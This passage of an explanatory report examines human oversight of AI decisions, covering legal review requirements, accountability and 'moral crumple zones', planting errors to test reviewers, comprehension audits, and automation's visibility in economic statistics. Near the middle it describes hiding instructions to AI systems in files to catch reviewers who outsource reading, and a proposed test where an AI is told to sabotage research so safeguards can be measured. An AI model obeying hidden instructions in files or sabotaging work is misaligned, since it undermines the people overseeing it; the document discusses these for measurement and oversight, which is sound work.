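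These duties do not apply yet. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, on 7 May 2026 (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety rules already cover, such as machinery.

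### American rules that require a person

Some American states specify by law what a human reviewer must do for particular decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting an AI system deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may do that, by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and to use "independent medical judgment". Both laws apply to denials, so an insurer may still let software approve claims.

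California's privacy regulator has also made rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automation for these decisions generally has to tell people about the system and let them opt out. These duties don't apply if the business has a person "review and analyze" the system's output and other relevant information, and that person knows how to interpret the output and has the authority to change the decision.

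The table shows how these tests apply to a reviewer who has the power to change a refusal but approves it in ten seconds without opening the file.

| Rule | What it requires of the person | Is ten seconds enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, as regulators read it | More than "a token gesture" | No |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "Meaningful human involvement" | No, under the ICO's draft guidance |
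| UK rules for intelligence services | "An opportunity" to change the decision | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | Possibly |
| California SB 1120 | "Reviewing and considering" the patient's case | No |
| Arizona HB 2175 | "Independent medical judgment" on each denial | Almost certainly not |
| California privacy rules | To "review and analyze" the relevant information | No |

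An empty approval would fail most of these tests if somebody could prove it was empty. None of them sets a minimum review time, but reviewers could meet one just by waiting. American regulators already expected more than Cigna's 1.2-second reviews, but those reviews came to light only through leaked documents. The new wording makes such a case easier to win but does little to help a patient discover that a review was empty.

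### What a professional signature claims

Professions had rules about signing work done by others long before AI could do such work. These rules differ in what they require the signer to have done.

American engineers have the strictest of these rules. A licensed engineer may put her seal on plans for a bridge or a building only if the work was in her "responsible charge". The model law on which many states base their rules defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbids its members to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control. It also expects the engineer in charge to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

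An engineer can still use assistants and software, as long as she directs the work. Buying finished drawings and sealing them after a glance is called plan stamping, and state boards discipline engineers for it. Some states let an engineer take over a design someone else began, but she must then review it thoroughly enough to accept full responsibility. If the insurance analyst had to meet this standard, she would fail it in her third year, because she receives complete assessments from a system she doesn't direct and she can't explain the premiums.

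Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to check the court filings they sign, whoever or whatever drafted them, but doesn't require them to have directed the work. By signing, they certify that the filing's claims have a basis in law and fact, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early case about AI in court filings, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a filing that his colleague Peter LoDuca signed. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up the cases it cited, several of which didn't exist. He had relied on Schwartz, who had decades of experience, to get the research right. The judge still fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly because the lawyers had stood by the fake cases after others questioned them.

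The firm shared that fine because the rule had changed. In 1989, the US Supreme Court held that courts could punish only the individual signer under Rule 11, because the duty was personal. A 1993 amendment made the firm jointly responsible in all but exceptional circumstances. The firm therefore has a reason to give its lawyers time to check what they sign.

Chief executives can't check every entry in a large company's accounts, and American law doesn't require them to. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and the finance chief certify that they have reviewed the report and know of no material falsehood in it. An executive who knew nothing could honestly make the second statement, so the two officers also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed those controls so that important information reaches them, and have evaluated whether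 the controls work. Knowingly signing a false certification can be a crime.

This is the most realistic model for someone who supervises thousands of machine decisions. A chief underwriter could truthfully sign a statement that she had tested the AI system against past claims, knew where it went wrong and had arranged for people to examine the difficult cases. That promise differs from the one a property owner reads into the analyst's signature, so the letter would have to make the difference clear. An analyst who is only one of those controls should not have to sign as though she were the engineer.

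### Who takes the blame

Making the signer responsible can put the blame on someone who had little power to prevent the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

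One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to believe that an open valve had closed. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, though others had designed the control room that misled them.

In a later case, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. In a 2021 Slate essay, the technology policy researchers Ben Green and Amba Kak point out that most of the blame fell on the operator in the driver's seat. Yet investigators found that the car had failed to stop because Uber's engineers had made it less responsive to objects it couldn't identify. The operator shared some of the blame, since investigators also concluded that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed her job as well as the car, and people's attention predictably fails in that kind of job.

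Blaming the operator can also leave the problem in place, as the insurance analyst's queue shows. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, she can review only 24 of her 60 drafts a day, and the company needs two and a half analysts instead of one. As long as she alone is held responsible for missed errors, the company has no reason to hire more.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. The Maine court made Fannie Mae pay for an affidavit that Jeffrey Stephan signed without reading, and Deloitte had to refund part of its fee. The operator seems most likely to be blamed when an organisation can claim that it gave her full discretion and she failed to use it.

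Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, because they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. Requiring oversight then makes things worse, in his view, by giving governments and vendors a reason to use systems they could not otherwise defend. In the Slate essay, he and Kak note that the developers of a tool for predicting child abuse answered critics by saying human decision-makers kept full discretion.

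More recent research supports part of this. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes work in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When the guidance later became wrong, these people were less able to detect even obvious errors. He warns that American states now writing human review into their rules for public agencies may "confuse human presence with human judgment".

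This evidence is stronger against relying on human oversight alone than against having any oversight. Reviewers catch some errors, and a flawed system may still be better with a reviewer than without one. Green's point about legitimacy depends on what an agency would have done without the promise of human review. An ineffective reviewer does harm if the agency would have rejected the system, but even a weak reviewer may help if the agency would have used it anyway.

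### Redress and the burden of proof

The best argument for keeping a named person is that people harmed by a wrong decision need someone to challenge. In the SCHUFA case, two companies each left it to the other to give the woman an explanation. In the Maine foreclosure, the homeowner's lawyer could question Stephan because his name was on the affidavit, even though his signature was worthless as evidence about the loan.

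This argument supports having a contact who can explain and reverse a decision and be made to testify, but it doesn't require that person to bear the consequences of the mistake. Legal 500 reports that the ICO has suggested companies register each AI agent to an "owner". That owner would have real control if they could restrict the agent or switch it off, but would be a crumple zone if they were only a name on a register.

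Green proposes to put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for the decision in question and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. An agency that promised careful review by officials would have to test whether officials working under the planned conditions catch the system's errors.

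One objection is that this asks more of a new system than of the people it replaces. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 8 per cent of claims when its clerks work alone, and 5 per cent when an algorithm recommends decisions that the clerks approve. Blocking the algorithm because the office can't show that the clerks catch any errors would leave more people without money they are owed. It would be better to let the office defend the system on its error rate, provided it stops presenting the clerks as a safeguard and gives claimants a proper appeal.

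Green wrote about governments, but the GDPR already applies part of his idea to companies. A company that processes personal data must be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's basic principles, as the CJEU repeated in the SCHUFA case. Courts or legislators could extend this duty to the reviewer's work by treating a refusal as automated unless the company can show what the reviewer did. The applicant whose loan the analyst refused in ten seconds has no access to the bank's logs, but under that rule the bank would have to produce them or have the refusal treated as automated.

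## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are really reviewing?

How often reviewers override an AI system proves very little by itself about whether they are really reviewing its decisions. If the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and reviewers override it in 2 per cent, they may have found every error or picked cases at random. A bank that had to prove its staff really review loan refusals would probably start with this override rate, because the bank's software already records it.

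### Two rates instead of one

Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, three reviewers each override 20 drafts, and overriding a correct draft makes it wrong. The figures for the reviewer who overrides at random are averages.

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts overridden (of 20) | Correct drafts overridden (of 980) | Override rate | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
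| Finds half the errors | 10 | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| Picks at random | 0.4 | 19.6 | 2% | 39.2 |

Without a reviewer, there would be 20 wrong decisions. The reviewer who finds half the errors therefore does not reduce that number, and the one who picks at random nearly doubles it.

To tell them apart, the bank needs the detection rate d, which is the share of wrong drafts a reviewer overrides, and the false override rate f, the share of correct drafts she overrides. If p is the AI's error rate, her override rate is

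pd + (1 − p)f.

If p is the share of the AI's drafts that are wrong, and a reviewer overrides wrong drafts with probability d and correct ones with probability f, many combinations of d and f give the same overall override rate. Her review reduces the number of errors only if pd is greater than (1 − p)f. When 2 per cent of drafts are wrong, she has to be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong draft as a correct one. If the AI improves until only 0.5 per cent are wrong, she has to be more than 199 times as likely.

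A very high override rate is ambiguous too. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites a pooled estimate that clinicians override about 90 per cent of computerised alerts. This could mean that the clinicians are careless or that most alerts are useless. The paper proposes measuring companies' use of AI from their operating records, and acknowledges that its method would give the best score to a team that completes a lot of work, escalates little and overrides nothing.

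Researchers often measure rates of over-reliance and under-reliance by having people answer before they see the AI's answer. When the two answers differ, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts a switch to a wrong answer as over-reliance and a refusal to switch to a right one as under-reliance. Measuring the rates separately can change how a system is judged. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers made them more accurate when its first choice was right, but didn't help noticeably when it was wrong. The result was more encouraging in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people doing a legal task caught most of the AI's mistakes.

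These researchers knew the right answers, but an insurer would have to wait for floods to reveal its mistakes or have a second analyst assess a random sample of buildings without seeing the drafts. The second method measures both rates, but at an error rate of 2 per cent, the analyst would have to assess about 1,450 buildings to find 29 wrong drafts. That would take about 12 weeks at 20 minutes per building.

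### Planting errors

Planting errors is quicker. Airports do this because real bombs are so rare that a screener could be bad at spotting them for years without anyone finding out. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described software that would insert fake threats into X-ray images of baggage and record each screener's response for the American aviation regulator.

In a technique called Threat Image Projection, software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If it did, she examines the bag again without the picture. If not, staff inspect the bag further. The system also alerts her when she misses a projected threat.

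In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million such projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projections were more likely to find the real items, but the screeners as a group found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the projections. An organisation can therefore use planted errors to compare reviewers and see whether they are improving, but the results probably overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

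How many planted errors a company needs depends on what it wants to know. If a reviewer catches exactly 90 per cent of errors, the chance that she catches 29 in a row is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors has just under a 5 per cent chance of catching all 29 planted ones, so a reviewer who does catch all 29 has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that she catches at least 90 per cent of such errors. If she misses one, she must catch 45 out of 46 to show the same. To show that she catches at least 95 per cent, she must catch 59 without a miss, and for 99 per cent she must catch 299. The insurance analyst gets sixty drafts a day, so if one in fifty contained a planted error, she would see 29 in about five weeks.

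Failing this test proves little, because a reviewer who really catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29. Exposing somebody who isn't reading takes far fewer planted errors. If the analyst reads half her drafts and catches every error in those, she has a 97 per cent chance of missing at least one of five planted errors.

Comparing individuals takes more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took an average of 214 projections. The analyst would need almost nine months to see that many.

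Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. At the airport, detection of projected threats rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the pictures. Some projections also look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from their airport. In about one in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other objects, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that screeners would have missed 12.8 per cent of threats without this flaw, instead of 11.7 per cent. Easy images distorted the results at this airport much more, since leaving out the simplest baggage images lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points.

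The same is probably true of written work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts that contained planted mistakes, such as transposed digits, a figure from an earlier period or another company's figure. Such mistakes are easy to create, but an insurer also needs to plant omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. Human reviewers might miss different things, but an analyst can't notice that a draft leaves out a fire unless she knows about the fire from the file.

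The most realistic errors to plant are probably ones the AI system has actually made, with names and addresses changed. The company should also include drafts it knows are correct, to measure false overrides. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this by giving AI reviewers a clean copy of each paper as well as three copies with planted errors. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid.

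The software must also remove each planted error before the letter reaches the client, even if the analyst has approved it. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) proposes planting errors in the review of funding applications, but only in made-up applications. An insurer could likewise invent a warehouse, but an analyst who looked up the address would discover the test.

If the analyst pastes every draft into her own AI system, she might catch the planted errors without reading anything. The company could detect this by hiding an instruction to AI systems in some of the files, as the organisers of ICML did in submitted papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) recommends such "targeted verification" over judging whether a text looks machine-written.

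### Time, edits and comments

Most companies already have data on how long reviewers spend on a draft and what they change. A common measure of these changes is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character edits that turn the draft into the final version.

| Measure | What it can show | Why it can mislead | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per draft | That the reviewer had too little time to read it | She may have been doing something else | Leave the draft open |
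| Edit distance | That she changed the text | Important corrections can be tiny | Reword a few sentences |
| Keystrokes and clicks | Whether she opened the underlying file | Reading and thinking need no typing | Open the file and close it |
| Comments | What she noticed | A good draft may need none | Have an AI system write them |

Changing a premium from $12,000 to $42,000 has an edit distance of one, while replacing "large" with "substantial" has an edit distance of ten. By this measure, a reviewer who improves the style of every letter would appear to do far more than one who corrects a serious mistake each day.

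Software that treats a long pause as idleness could penalise the best reviewers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the programmers who fixed silent defects spent more of their time not typing than those who missed them, perhaps because they were thinking. However, a long pause doesn't show that someone is reviewing, since they may be away from their desk.

Patterns across many drafts are more informative than totals. If the analyst spends about 90 seconds on every draft, whether the file has five pages or eighty, she is almost certainly not reading the long ones. A believable pattern is also harder to fake than a total, since she would have to find out which files deserve more time.

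For AI research, Bodkin and colleagues suggest auditing the records of people's exchanges with AI agents. An auditor could see how precisely people specified the work, how often they questioned what an agent was doing, how long they inspected its output and whether they corrected its documentation. Bodkin and colleagues would use these signs only to choose what to investigate, because steady figures don't prove that anybody understands the work. A company could test any such measure by planting errors in drafts. If analysts who spend less time on each draft don't miss more of the errors, time per draft is a poor guide to who is really reviewing.

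### Measuring the oversight gap

Planted errors can measure how well people review the work they receive, but not how much work is never sent to a reviewer. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies, several of which are meant to track the gap between the oversight that is needed and the oversight that takes place. This gap can be large even at a company with enough capable reviewers, because the company may skip reviews to save time or money.

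A permission list would record which actions AI systems may take, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and how much human approval each one needs. Companies already have to make these choices, so the list should be fairly easy to compile. It would show where a company relies on human approval, but Chan and colleagues warn that exceptions may be common and that the approval "could be perfunctory".

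To learn what happens in practice, an organisation could survey the people who make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model. It could ask them whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant changes, and how they oversaw the AI. It could also put these questions on the form that people sign when they approve a decision, though signers might understate the AI's part to protect their reputations.

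Another metric is how researchers divide their time. Software would classify what is on their screens, separating tasks such as writing code from reviewing AI output. If output per person doubled and review time stayed the same, each piece would get half as much review time on average. The software can't measure mental effort, though, or record time spent working out a problem away from the screen.

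A retrospective on defects is the most direct way to measure the gap, and the most laborious. The company would take a random sample of AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed each piece and how, whether AI helped with the review, and what defects were found, how serious they were and when they were found. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that later checks may miss some defects, which can make reviewers look better than they are. Suppose reviewers find 80 defects and later checks find another 20. The reviewers seem to have caught 80 per cent, but if 20 more are never found, they caught only 67 per cent. A company that plants errors knows the total from the start.

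Comparing reviewed work with unreviewed work can make review look less effective than it is. If a company sends its riskiest code to human reviewers, that code may have more defects than the rest even after careful review.

Chan and colleagues also propose an experiment in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a copy of its working environment, then counts how often the company's safeguards catch the attempt. This resembles planting errors, except that the AI can choose where to hide the damage. The safeguards may perform better in this test than they do on a busy day.

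Most of these figures would come from the companies themselves, which might play down automation for fear of regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest having independent organisations corroborate the figures and sharing the most sensitive ones only with auditors or key officials. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of the metrics has a level at which a company should stop, and propose an examination that people can fail.

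### Examining the people responsible

A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. Bodkin and colleagues designed it for leading AI companies, where outside auditors would work for months.

1. The auditors choose a contribution, meaning a piece of work with a purpose of its own, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. It may combine the work of hundreds of AI agents, but whoever directed it and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of poor review.
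2. They study the code, results and records without telling the people responsible. Then they call a meeting at notice too short for anyone to catch up on what they don't know.
3. At the meeting, which might last up to ninety minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They also have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work.
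4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They expect deep knowledge of the design, the code and the process, and reasonable familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. Different people can answer different questions, but one critical gap is enough for a failure.
5. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have checked. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues in the meantime. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its right to release anything. Individuals should face no punishment.

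Nobody has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits without binding consequences. If 10 per cent of contributions would fail, 22 random audits would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the auditors' initial training or the work of giving them access. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, which a leading AI company could easily manage.

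It would be far too much work for a two-page insurance letter. In a simpler version, a senior underwriter could pick a letter approved that morning and ask the analyst to justify the premium. But with the file in front of her, she might work out a good answer on the spot, which would show only that she could have reviewed the draft. Bodkin and colleagues face the same difficulty, so their auditors also look for evidence from the time of the work.

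The auditors' independence is a more serious problem, because a failed audit can delay a release. Managers may pressure an internal auditor, and an external one may depend on the company for income or access to its models. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be mandatory audits by outsiders the company can't choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

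Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors were easy to fool. They would check whether two auditors agree on at least 90 per cent of their ratings, but the same fluent answer could fool both. A better check would be to include, without telling the auditors, a few engineers who had never worked on the contribution and had spent an hour with an AI-written summary of it. If the auditors passed them, the examination would be too easy.

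### What monitoring costs reviewers

Some of these methods are much more intrusive than others. Software that classifies everything on a researcher's screen may also capture a message to her doctor, while a planted error shows only how she handled one test. Monitoring can also distort the work. The freelancers in Almog's study followed good advice less often when they knew somebody would see them switch to it.

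*Civilizational Metamaterials* proposes telling reviewers in advance about quality checks, explaining the planted errors afterwards, and using only anonymous results for the whole group. Airport screeners have less protection. European rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold, and Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

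Pooled results are quick to collect, since ten analysts would see 29 planted errors between them in about two and a half days. But the company has to keep individual records to identify an analyst who isn't reading, because the team would still catch about 90 per cent of the errors if nine analysts caught every error they saw and the tenth read nothing.

The organisation could let the software hold those records and give a manager an analyst's name only after she has missed five errors in a row. An analyst who read nothing would reach that point in just over four working days. One who read half her drafts would take about ten weeks on average. A careful analyst who catches 90 per cent of errors would have a one in 100,000 chance of missing any particular five in a row, so her manager would almost certainly never see her record.

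## How far could automation go before economic statistics showed it?

Suppose the insurance company employs 100 analysts, who each work 40 hours a week and assess two buildings a day. They produce 1,000 assessments a week, at four hours each. The company then installs an AI system that takes over the tasks that used to fill 70 per cent of their time, and dismisses nobody. Each assessment now takes 1.2 hours of an analyst's time, which frees 2,800 of the office's 4,000 weekly hours. The effect on economic statistics depends on how the analysts spend those hours.

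| Per week | Before | Freed time becomes leisure | Freed time becomes output | Freed time becomes checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hours the company reports | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours people really work | 4,000 | 1,200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Assessments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,333 | 1,000 |
| Assessments per reported hour | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

### Leisure, output or checking

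If the analysts keep the saved time for themselves, as the "secret cyborgs" do, each of them finishes the week's work by Tuesday lunchtime. Output per hour of real work has more than tripled, but productivity statistics don't change because they divide output by reported hours. Jobs and pay also stay the same, so the only figure that changes is the company's software bill.

If the analysts spend the time checking drafts, the statistics look exactly the same, although the company is in a much better position. Its premiums should be more accurate, but that would appear only in its losses, perhaps years later.

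Automation is easiest to detect when it increases output and somebody buys the extra. If the company sells assessments to other insurers at the old price, its revenue from them more than triples, but if it assesses only the buildings it insures, it has no use for another 2,333 assessments a week. Even a large rise in sales could be hard to spot in national figures. If analysts like these produced 1 per cent of a country's output and sold everything extra at the old price, national output would rise by 2.3 per cent. Spread over five years, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which normal fluctuations could easily hide.

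Wages could rise or fall. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the direction depends on which tasks a machine takes over. Software took over the simpler parts of American accounting clerks' work, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work required more expertise, and over about four decades the clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their number fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their job, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. More people could then do the job, so the number of clerks rose by 175 per cent and their wages fell by 13 per cent.

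The AI system in the office has taken over the expert part of the analysts' work, which is judgement. On this theory, the analysts' pay should eventually fall, probably starting with new recruits, since employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff. But the number of analysts could rise, so a statistician looking for job losses could find job growth instead.

Even if the company wanted a smaller office, jobs might disappear slowly. If a tenth of the analysts left each year and the company replaced none of them, it would take more than eleven years to get from 100 analysts to the 30 it needs. Layoff counts would include none of these departures. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That count depends on the reasons companies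 give, and some may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

### What the Danish registers showed

Denmark has the best data for testing whether official records show changes inside jobs. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations. The survey covered 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect early, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and software developers. The paper compares how chatbot users and similar non-users had fared since ChatGPT appeared, and rules out an average effect of more than 2 per cent on earnings or recorded hours as of December 2024.

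The survey answers showed far more change. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff to use them, 93 per cent of workers had used one for work, and 19 per cent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Where employers had taken at least some of these steps, about 17 per cent of users had new tasks because of chatbots, including reviewing AI output. Among all users, 85 per cent said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Most therefore seem to have used it to produce more or to check work rather than for leisure, although people may be reluctant to report leisure in a survey about work.

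Most of these workers had automated very little, so this doesn't prove that the registers would miss an office where AI does 70 per cent of the work. According to Fortune (2025), an earlier version of the study found that workers saved 3 per cent of their time on average and that 3 to 7 per cent of their productivity gains reached them as higher pay. At the upper end, that would raise pay by about 0.2 per cent, which is too small to detect. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or reported substantial gains, which is more informative, but their data end in 2024, before AI agents were common in offices.

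One official series, the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, counts AI use directly. It showed the share of firms using AI rising from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. But it would count the insurance company as one firm using AI whether the company's system did 1 per cent of the analysts' work or 70 per cent.

Unemployment, income per head and GDP are poor guides to where AI could change work. Chopra (2026), in *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up*, found that each explained only about 5 per cent of the variation among American states in how far AI's abilities overlap with the skills people use at work. The overlap measures what AI could do, so this finding isn't evidence that AI has already taken over the work unnoticed.

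### The people a company doesn't hire

If the insurance company stops replacing analysts who leave, the people most affected are those it would have hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for this pattern in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. The study divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

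Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs weren't leaving faster, and base pay had not adjusted. Almost none of this is visible in total employment, because workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the total. Total employment grew by 6 per cent in the sample, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed group.

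Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They compared the most and least exposed groups of occupations while allowing for other possible causes.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of college graduates | 9 |
| All three | 8 (could be chance) |

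Allowing for education makes the largest difference, but that difference is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be especially good at what people learn at college. In the second case, allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Danish registers give another reason for doubt. Young workers' employment fell in exposed occupations there too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not account for the fall. In favor of the AI explanation, the American declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them work. Higher interest rates would not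 obviously produce that difference.

AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet tell how much. The pattern became public in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and finding it required monthly data by age and occupation from millions of payslips. If this is how automation appears in the statistics, it takes years to show, and even then the cause is disputed.

### More code, few more products

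Programmers have used much of the time AI saves them to produce more, but the gain in output shrinks as the work gets closer to reaching a customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

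Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to autonomous agents, made 180 per cent more commits (recorded batches of code changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects and produced 30 per cent more finished releases. More new apps also appeared in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced, X, with human effort, H. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, meaning that neither is much use without the other. If both start at 1 and count equally, the output of a stage is

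Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling X while H stays the same raises Y by 21 per cent. Making X infinitely large raises it by only 26 per cent. (The equal weights are an assumption to keep the example simple.)

An economist would therefore see an enormous boom in commits but very little change in what customers use. The study is limited because developers chose whether to adopt the tools and because it leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. But it gives a reason why AI could be doing most of the work at one stage without much effect on GDP.

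### Why AI spending is a poor gauge

Every automated task uses some computing power, but total spending on AI is an unreliable measure of how much work it does because the same work can cost very different amounts. Suppose the company pays its analysts $75 an hour, so the 2,800 freed hours cost it $210,000 a week. If the AI system costs $1 per assessment, the weekly bill for 1,000 assessments is less than half a per cent of that. If the company instead uses several agents that check one another, at $20 per assessment, the bill rises to about 10 per cent, although AI does the same share of the analysts' tasks.

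For a whole country, let S be spending on AI for work, W the wage bill, and r the AI cost of replacing a dollar's worth of wages. If all the spending goes on replacing people's work, the automated share of work is

S / (r × W).

Suppose AI laboratories earn $100 billion a year from employers in a country that pays $10 trillion in wages. Spending on AI is then 1 per cent of wages. If r, the price of AI work as a fraction of the wage for the same work, is 1, AI does about 1 per cent of the work. It does 2 per cent if r is 0.5, 20 per cent if r is 0.05, and half if r is 0.02. These numbers are invented. Real ones would be harder to use because laboratories' revenue figures are often unaudited, and they include subscriptions that people use at home but leave out models that companies run on their own computers.

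Spending can also make automation look more advanced than it is, because companies pay for failed attempts too. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 model succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, the highest rate so far, with a budget of up to $150 per project. Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, puts the average price of the human work at $632.60 per project and the median at $200.

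If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price. The actual cost was lower because it didn't always reach the limit. Even so, r is small only for work that AI usually gets right. Spending on AI therefore tends to overstate automation where AI often fails and understate it where AI does the job cheaply and well, which is where hidden automation could go furthest.

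### What happens when the AI stops

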